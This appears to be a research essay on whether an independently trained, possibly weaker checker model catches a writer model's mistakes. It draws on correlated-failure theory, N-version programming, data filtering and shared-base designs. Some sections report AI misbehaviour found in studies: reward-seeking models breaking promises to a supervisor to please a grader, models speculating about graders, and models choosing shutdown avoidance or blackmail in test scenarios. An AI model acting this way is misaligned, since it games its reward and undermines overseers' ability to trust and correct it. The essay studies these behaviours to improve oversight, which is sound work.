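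The people who produce a developer's training data may work for a contractor that also serves its rivals. Developers can change contractors, as OpenAI and reportedly Google moved to do in 2025 after Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. They did not want a competitor to learn their plans. An exclusive contract, besides protecting such plans, would help to keep training data separate. It would have to reserve the written instructions and tasks, as well as the workers, for one developer, and forbid the workers to draft answers with a chatbot.

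Teams building vintage models aim to exclude modern text, but even they find it hard to avoid modern models in post-training. Levine and colleagues post-trained talkie in three steps. They first trained it on questions and answers taken from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then gave it new prompts, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its responses, and trained it to make the preferred ones more likely. Claude's average rating of talkie's responses to separate test prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

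The second step didn't train talkie on anything Claude had written, but it still moved talkie towards the kind of answer Claude rates highly. After this training, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a modern web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably has such effects, and hope to use vintage models as judges in future. A developer of a separate checker would likewise need to use its own pretrained model as the judge, and that model would probably be worse at judging at first.

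Luo and colleagues were much stricter with TypewriterLM. They built every answer from a passage written before 1914. A program rejected any answer containing a word or number that was not in the passage, but allowed common function words such as "the" and "this" and differences such as word endings and scanning errors. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the best 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for other answers, which produced almost 288,000 more pairs. But another language model still helped choose which pairs to keep in both sets.

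The point-in-time models had the least separate post-training. Kelly and colleagues used modern collections of instructions and answers, much of which other models had written, and removed the examples that mentioned later events, about 11% of roughly 740,000.

| Model | Who wrote the questions | Who wrote the answers | How the team graded or filtered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Authors of old books, then synthetic prompts | Authors of old books, then talkie, partly in chats with Claude | Claude graded the answers |
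| TypewriterLM | Claude, then TypewriterLM | The team, from passages in old texts | A word-matching program and a language model |
| Point-in-time models | Modern people and models | Modern people and models | A filter for later events |

Luo and colleagues report that their chat models are comparable with other vintage models that had more help from modern models, so strict separation did not obviously make TypewriterLM worse. But all of these vintage models are weak assistants, and quoting old books can teach a model to answer a question politely but not to find a bug in a large program.

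### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers would remove the need for a rival's model as a grader. A program can compare the solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. The developer could write its own tasks, so that flaws in a supplier's tests would not affect both its model and its rivals' models. Automatic grading works well for mathematics and programming, but no program can reliably score a legal opinion or a literature review.

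Different tasks can also teach the same habits, because training reinforces anything that tends to go with a high score. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. In a simple case where training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its score, the equation is:

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and score / average score

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader will look for, and those answers score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. The covariance is 0.025 and the average score is 0.55, so the share of answers with the trait rises by 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten rounds at the same scores, it would reach 86%. The equation has no term for the subject of the tasks. If guessing what the grader wants helps with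 both mathematics and programming, a developer that trains on one and a rival that trains on the other could end up with models that share the trait.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea in a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Patterns of internal activity associated with correct answers at the start still generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. These changes levelled off after about three to five of the 20 training steps, while accuracy kept improving.

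One habit that could spread in this way is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards instead of on what its developer or user wants. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing a model's beliefs about the grader:

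1. They took two copies of OpenAI's o3 from the same point in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

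Late in the run, the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's behavior depended much more on what its documents said about the grader. The tendency to follow the grader also rose on average across 14 programming tests, though the amount varied by test.

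Højmark and colleagues point to similar signs in other companies' models. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. The training method could produce this habit whatever the data, or the habit could come from the data itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic train on much of the same web text, including many discussions of how developers grade models. Comparing their models therefore can't show which is the cause.

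Theory suggests that training on a wide variety of tasks may make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Trying to please the grader may help with every task, so it can get more reinforcement than a trick that helps with only one in a hundred. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy model, where enough task variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Two developers could therefore both encourage reward-seeking by training on large, varied sets of tasks, even if the sets had no tasks in common.

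In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on details that differ between companies, in which case a developer might be able to avoid it by choosing a different training method.

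Graders are imperfect, so a writer that has learned to satisfy one may produce work that looks right but isn't. A checker that has learned the same idea of what looks right may approve it. To reduce this risk, a developer could plant known errors in sound work and reward the checker for finding them without flagging anything else. A program can score this task without a rival's model, and the checker would be rewarded for finding faults that the writer's grader might have missed. The checker could still learn to look for the kinds of error its developer tends to plant, so the planted errors would have to resemble those that real writers make.

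## When does a weaker but more independent checker catch more?

A weaker checker can catch more of another model's mistakes than a stronger one if its own mistakes overlap much less with that model's. In the example below, the weaker checker misses four times as many faults overall as the stronger one, yet leaves fewer of the model's mistakes uncaught. But it may flag far more sound work. Software research from the 1980s also suggests that separately developed systems still share many failures.

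### The chance that both models miss a fault

Suppose two models look for faults in the same work. The first misses a share p₁ of the faults, the second misses a share p₂, and r is their error correlation. Then:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of faults that both models would miss if their misses were independent. The second comes from the definition of a correlation. If each model scores 1 for every fault it misses and 0 for every fault it finds, the correlation between their scores is the share that both miss, minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and rearranging gives the formula.

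Take a first model that misses 5% of faults, and two possible checkers:

- The strong checker also misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Both models miss 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1% of faults.
- The weak checker misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. Both models miss 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.087 = 0.0187, or 1.9% of faults.

Out of 10,000 faults, the first model misses 500. The strong checker finds 190 of those and the weak one finds 313. The strong checker would find more faults than the weak one if each worked alone, but the first model has already found most of them.

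The next table shows how bad a checker can get before it loses its advantage over the strong one.

| Correlation with the first model | The checker stays ahead until it misses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% of faults |
| 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0 | 62% |

The top row may matter most for disjoint training, because a restricted corpus would probably weaken a large model only slightly. If the restriction raised the checker's miss rate from 5% to 7%, the correlation would need to fall only from 0.6 to about 0.5 for the checker to catch as many errors as before. The miss rate could rise much further on subjects the corpus leaves out.

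The correlations in the example are invented, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similarly wide gap among real judges, with much lower correlations between frontier and open-weight models than between frontier models. Different miss rates alone can produce part of such a gap. If the first model misses 5% of faults, both models can miss the same fault in at most 5% of cases, so the correlation between its misses and those of a checker that misses 20% cannot exceed 0.46. A low correlation may therefore reflect the checker's weakness more than its independent knowledge.

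### False alarms

The formula ignores false alarms, so it can make a useless checker look good. A program that flags 60% of items at random misses 40% of faults. Its misses are unrelated to the first model's, so only 2% of faults get past both. By this measure, the program beats the strong checker.

Suppose the work contains 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are faulty, and the first model misses 50 of the faulty ones. The table assumes that the strong checker flags 2% of sound claims and the weak one flags 10%.

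| Checker | Missed faults it finds, out of 50 | Sound claims it flags | Share of its flags that are faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 180 | 9.5% |
| Weak | 31 | 900 | 3.3% |
| Random | 30 | 5,400 | 0.6% |

The weak checker finds 12 more faults than the strong one but raises 720 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra fault. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra fault takes five hours of work to find. That may be worthwhile when checking drug doses but not restaurant reviews.

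If people can review only 199 flags, the weak checker catches fewer faults. A random 199 of its flags would contain about 7 faults, while the strong checker's 199 flags contain 19. To do better, the weak checker would have to rank its flags well enough to put the likeliest faults first.

Weaker checkers do seem to raise more false alarms in practice. Lu and colleagues found that larger checkers consistently rejected fewer correct answers. Larger checkers also often accepted more wrong answers, though this trend was less consistent. A fair test would therefore adjust both checkers until they flag the same share of correct answers, then compare the errors they miss.

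### Software written several times over

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The system would be much more reliable than a single version if the versions failed independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

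Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight versions failed.

The programmers made the same mistakes even though they worked separately. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result when the computer works with limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than the common ones, so the faults left in a well-tested program would mostly be ones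 that others share. If post-training has a similar effect on language models, it could help explain why more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

The experiment also includes real cases where a worse program made a better partner. The table shows how often three of the Virginia programs failed on the same test as two of the California programs.

| Program | Its failures | Shared with program 20 (936 failures) | Shared with program 22 (9,656 failures) |
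|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,297 | 325 | 52 |
| 6 | 1,149 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 323 | 323 | 36 |

Program 22 was the least reliable of all 27, and failed about ten times as often as program 20. Yet program 20 failed on every test that program 8 failed, while program 22 failed on only 36 of them. Program 8's failures had a correlation of 0.59 with program 20's and 0.02 with program 22's, close to the values in the invented example. Program 22 also produced many more false alarms. It was wrong on 9,620 tests that program 8 got right, compared with 613 for program 20. For program 6, the more reliable program was also the better partner, so reliability alone was not enough to choose the right partner.

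Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the result, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, majority votes among three of the programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs.

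In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

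Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. A vote of three fails only when at least two programs fail together, and the worst trios still failed on 419 tests.

A larger study found a case where accuracy mattered more than independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. Sets of five programs from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain, but they were fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91%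 for mixed sets. This is probably because strong models produced more programs that passed the initial screening, so they made up more of the single-model sets.

Voting is a harsh test for weak models, because two weak programs that share a mistake can outvote a strong one that is right. A weak checker that only flags possible mistakes for someone to examine cannot overrule the writer.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped least between certain strong models. A better checker therefore does not necessarily share more mistakes than a worse one, although Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that trend on multiple-choice questions. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, barely changed the overlap.

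### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why programs written independently should fail together, a year before the Knight and Leveson experiment appeared in a journal. The argument applies equally to models trained on separate random samples of the same text.

Let θ be the chance that a model trained in a certain way fails on a particular item. Hard items have a high θ and easy items a low one. If two developers train models in this way without any contact, the chance that both fail on that item is θ × θ, or θ². Averaging over all the items gives:

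average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what the rate of joint failure would be if failures were independent over the whole set. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between items, so it is positive unless every item is equally hard. When difficulty does differ, two models that fail independently on each item still fail together more often over the whole set than the first term implies. This is because one model's failure on an item of unknown difficulty is evidence that the item is hard, which makes it more likely that the other model has failed too.

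For example, suppose models fail 1% of the time on easy items, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of the time on the hard remainder. Each model then fails 5% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, two models would both fail on 0.25% of items, but here they both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%. The variance of the failure rate across items is 0.0144, and dividing it by 0.05 × 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.30 between the two models' failures.

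With this spread of difficulty, separating documents at random could not push the correlation much below 0.3, however carefully the developers removed duplicates, so the 0.1 in the first example would be unattainable. At a correlation of 0.3, a weaker checker catches more than the strong one only if it misses less than about 15% of faults.

Models that learn from different kinds of text may find different items hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by deliberately different methods. Let θ_A be the chance of failure for a model trained by method A, and θ_B the chance for method B. On a given item, both models fail with probability θ_A × θ_B, and so:

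average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both models. It is negative if items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the models then fail together less often than independent models would. The table uses the same numbers as before, so each model still fails on 5% of items, and 10% of items are hard for it.

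| Hard items that the two models have in common | Items on which both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1.69% |
| Half | 0.89% |
| None | 0.09% |

If the two models failed independently, both would fail on 0.25% of items. Even if half of the hard items remain hard for both models, joint failures fall by almost half.

A random division of the web corresponds to the first row of the table, because the same things are hard for both models. Dividing text by period, language or genre could move a pair of models to a lower row. The small models trained on *Britannica* and on dialogue had opposite strengths, which is what a developer would want. But long calculations and questions that nobody has answered would stay hard for both models, which would push the covariance back up.

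Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They report a positive covariance in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment, and a negative one only in a rather contrived case with planted errors.

A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. The square of θ_A − θ_B cannot be negative, so θ_A × θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair, with one model trained by each method, therefore fails together no more often than the average of the two matched pairs, in which both models are trained by the same method. If the matched pairs from two corpora fail together equally often, training the writer on one corpus and the checker on the other does not increase joint failures, and reduces them if the two corpora make different items hard.

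If the corpora differ in quality, the guarantee is less useful. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who has chosen the best available method, A, and wants to pair it with a very different one, B. If B is too unreliable, the mixed pair can be worse than two programs both written using A. But two other methods, each worse than both A and B, can make the best pair if they differ enough from each other. A company that picks the most capable writer first and then looks for a checker to suit it could miss that pair.

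Developers would therefore have to measure how often two models fail together, and a clear answer would take several thousand known faults. In the first example, a test with 1,000 faults would produce about 31 joint misses for the strong checker and 19 for the weak one, with each count varying by about five through chance. For life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

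A correlation measured on one task may also be wrong for another. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single number could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies from one input to the next. A developer would have to test the checker on the kind of work it will check.

### Can a weak checker follow the work?

All these calculations use a fixed miss rate for the checker, but that rate probably rises as the writer improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers and found that the writer's ability strongly affected how many wrong answers the checkers caught. Stronger writers made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A checker that misses 20% of a weak model's faults might therefore miss most of a frontier model's. If the checker is too weak to follow a proof or a large program, its independence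 doesn't help, because its verdicts are little better than the random flags in the earlier example.

Checking a solution can be easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged each step of their own work, while people judged the same steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly. The paper suggests that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the best solution writers.

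That comparison sets a low bar. If the writer got 60% of the steps right, a checker that approved every step would also be right 60% of the time. The models also judged their own work, so none of them had to follow a much stronger writer's work. But they were probably prone to repeat their own mistakes when checking, and a checker that made different mistakes might have done better.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with questions that depend on recalling facts. A model needs roughly the same knowledge to check the year a treaty was signed as to give the year itself.

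A separate corpus should help most with false claims that a writer learned from particular documents, but those are factual errors, which are not much easier to check than to avoid when answering. A weaker checker can keep up more easily in mathematics, but many of the shared mistakes there may come from the difficulty of the problem, which training on different text would not change. A weak checker may be most useful between these two cases, such as on a report whose conclusion rests on a popular but mistaken assumption. The checker could follow the argument and would have no reason to share the assumption.

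A weak model can also use tools, such as running a program against tests without understanding every line, or passing a formal proof to software that verifies each step. When a tool can settle the question, the checker needs only enough skill to use it and interpret the result. The checker's training data then matters less, because a strong model using the same tool would get the same answer.

Finally, a checker can be useful without producing the right answer, if its disagreement alerts someone who can find it. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

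Both systems had a safe response that worked whichever program was wrong. A person reviewing a frontier model's research may have no such response. If the checker objects to a step that neither it nor the reviewer can follow, the reviewer has to find an expert or set the work aside. Weak checkers are therefore most useful for catching errors that people can confirm once they know where to look, such as a wrong citation on page 90 of a long report.

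## Would it be enough to separate only part of the data?

Separating one part of the data may be enough when developers know which part causes the mistakes they worry about. In experiments, removing the text on one subject took away much of a model's knowledge of it and did little harm to the rest. But people want an independent checker mainly for mistakes that nobody has anticipated, and developers can't identify the text that causes those. Two models could instead share code and reference works but learn from different web pages. They might then have fewer mistakes in common, though nobody seems to have tested this on large models.

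### Removing one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering of the training text. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for technical terms that are common in dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group behind the project, the list has about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus.
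2. A small language model reads the other documents and removes those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document containing at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining. The table shows the results. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

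| Filter | Dangerous biology, options shown together | Dangerous biology, options scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then two-stage in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed all or nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing on questions where they could not compare the answer options. The small gains on general tests may be variation between training runs. Even the full filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

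Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject, the filtered models showed less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. A difference in pretraining data may therefore still have an effect after later training on a modest amount of shared text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

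When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they instead removed only the medical words and passages inside documents, it did about as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Much of the medical knowledge must therefore have come from fragments in documents about other things. They give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from phrases quoted on English pages. Two developers who divide a subject by document or website would leave many such fragments in both corpora.

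Anthropic got a more modest result when it removed text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Other abilities did not drop significantly.

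All of these filters remove knowledge that a checker needs. A model trained on no medical text cannot have learned the writer's false claims about a drug, but it cannot recognise them as false either. Its mistakes would look independent for the same reason that random flags do. The developer would have to replace the missing text with different text on the same subject, which none of these experiments did.

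In the nearest attempt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on dangerous biology to contain false information, then added the rewritten papers to a filtered model's training data. They hoped to suppress the real knowledge further, but the false papers often raised the model's score, perhaps because the model became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Looking things up may work better. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with it they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. So a checker could be trained without the popular web pages on a subject and consult a trusted handbook while checking, ideally one the writer does not use.

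### Text about how AI behaves

Models may also pick up the same habits from what people write about AI. If two models learned from the same stories about machines that deceive their makers, the model writing the work might tend to hide a fault, and the model checking it might tend to let the fault pass.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text matters by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on an ordinary corpus. Another was trained on that corpus after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, equal to about 1% of the training text, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

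The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
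| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

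But the scenarios are a simple test, and the models were too weak to act as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried some of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third on neither set. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

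The three copies ranked in the expected order on the scenarios Tice and colleagues wrote, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour mostly scored alike, and on agent tasks all three were about equal. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject more prominent to the model. OpenAI also used far less text than Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and added it only after pretraining, so its experiment doesn't exactly repeat theirs.

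Anthropic has had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AI systems acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Unlike OpenAI's, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

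In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about a specification for good conduct, and then on example conversations. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Young, of the research group Geodesic, reports that training on documents can also confine bad behaviour to a special mode in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

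Text about AI can clearly change how a model behaves, but how far the change spreads seems to depend on the documents and on the training that follows. Such text is also an odd candidate for separation, because developers want both the writer and the checker to be honest. If they know that some text encourages bad conduct, they should correct for it in both models instead of giving it to only one. Using the same corrective documents for both would add another shared influence. Tice and colleagues generated their corrective documents with models from OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and others.

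### Knowing which part matters

The same problem applies to false beliefs about the world. A developer who knows that two models share a false belief can add accurate documents to both corpora, or correct both models in post-training, without separating any data. Partial separation is most useful when developers know which subject the shared mistakes might be in but not what they are. For example, a hospital might worry about shared errors in medicine without being able to list any.

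Even then, finding the text is hard. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 papers that experts had already selected as relevant to dangerous biology. Those papers were part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. No similar collection exists for the mistakes that today's models share.

A filter that does well in tests may still fail on a real corpus. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of recognising text about weapons, and a method that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on documents they had generated for the test. But when they added it as a second stage to another filter and trained a model on the filtered data, the model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the test documents.

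False beliefs are probably even harder to filter out than subjects. Papers on dangerous biology contain rare technical terms, but a page claiming that people use only a tenth of their brains is written in ordinary words. A filter that searched for the claim would also delete the pages that refute it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. They point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Spiro found that several companies' models tend to overestimate the chance of technology events. This may also be a general tendency, since no single subject or set of pages contains it.

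Separating the data on one subject also helps only with faults in that subject. In the earlier example, the writer and the strong checker both missed 310 of 10,000 faults. If a tenth of those 310 concern medicine, even perfect separation of the medical text would remove at most 31 of them. The other 279 would remain, including any in subjects that nobody thought to separate.

### A shared base with separate additions

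Developers could save most of the cost of a second model by building both models on one base. The best-developed method is FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that parts of the network contain several alternative modules, or experts, and use only some of them for each token. The method works as follows:

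1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. It then freezes this model, so that later training cannot change it.
2. Each data owner copies the parts of the frozen model that process tokens one at a time. The copy becomes its expert.
3. The owner trains the expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data, alongside the frozen original. The attention layers, which pass information between tokens, stay frozen too.
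4. The developer puts all the experts into one model. For each token, a component called a router scores every expert and uses the four with the highest scores.

The router's score for an expert is:

score = r · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, r is a list learned from that owner's data, and r · x is larger when the token resembles that data. The number b is negative for every added expert and absent for the frozen public one, so an added expert scores higher than the public one only if it is a clearly better match for the token.

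Shi and colleagues tested this with seven separate collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 across their tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. In a smaller version with three added experts, the method averaged 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the collections apart during training therefore reduced the model's ability only a little.

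A company could give some experts to the writer and others to the checker. The two models would then differ in the subjects those experts cover. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little elsewhere. Similarly, two experts trained on different medical text might make different medical mistakes.

But most of what the models learned would still be identical. Both would contain the same frozen network, trained on 20 times as much text as any one expert, so a false claim from the public web would be in both unless an expert happened to override it. The router also uses the public expert often, even for text that another expert covers. Separating only part of the data therefore couldn't rule out one bad public document misleading both models. Tang and colleagues also found that traits passed between models through numbers unrelated to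 those traits most readily when the models began as the same network.

Letting the experts diverge further from the base would make them more independent, but it makes them hard to combine. When the experts weren't trained alongside the frozen model, the smaller version's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 before any final tuning of the router. A writer and a checker could avoid this problem because they never need to be combined, and each could be a copy of the whole base retrained on its own text. But Shi and colleagues found that models trained this way lost a lot of general ability. One retrained on code averaged only 30.7, well below the public model it started from.

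Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get similar modules from a single training run. The method, GRAM, adds a group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, changes only the virology neurons. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting those neurons removes the knowledge about as well as filtering the training data. A developer might train two medical modules on different text in one run and use one for writing and the other for checking. Nobody appears to have tried this, and Anthropic warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

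The post-training data would need to be separated too. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the FlexOlmo approach to post-training, but reports that this required substantial changes to the method. The paper also describes an older design, Branch-Train-MiX, which trains its experts separately and then trains the combined model further. In the original version, this further training uses all the experts' data together, which would undo the separation.

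### Separate models with a shared core

Developers can instead train two models from scratch on partly shared data. Both models would get the same essential material, such as code, mathematics and encyclopedias, but each would get different web pages.

About 3.9 trillion of the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in Reflection's corpus are code or mathematical web pages. If two models shared those and split everything else, each would have 8.8 trillion tokens, compared with 6.9 trillion under an even split of the whole corpus. More importantly, each would keep all of the code. However, 44% of each model's text would also be in the other's corpus.

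Sharing code and mathematics makes sense, because software can catch many of the mistakes in them. Whether to share research papers is harder to decide, because a checker needs them to judge scientific claims, but sharing them would expose both models to the same errors. For example, both models could learn the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from shared papers even if the developers divided every ordinary web page between them.

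The timing of the shared core may also matter. Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, and Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of text near the end could affect a model's behavior about as much as ten times that amount spread throughout. If the same is true of factual text, a shared core used late could influence both models out of proportion to its size. Developers could use the core early and finish with the separate text, though the models might be somewhat less capable.

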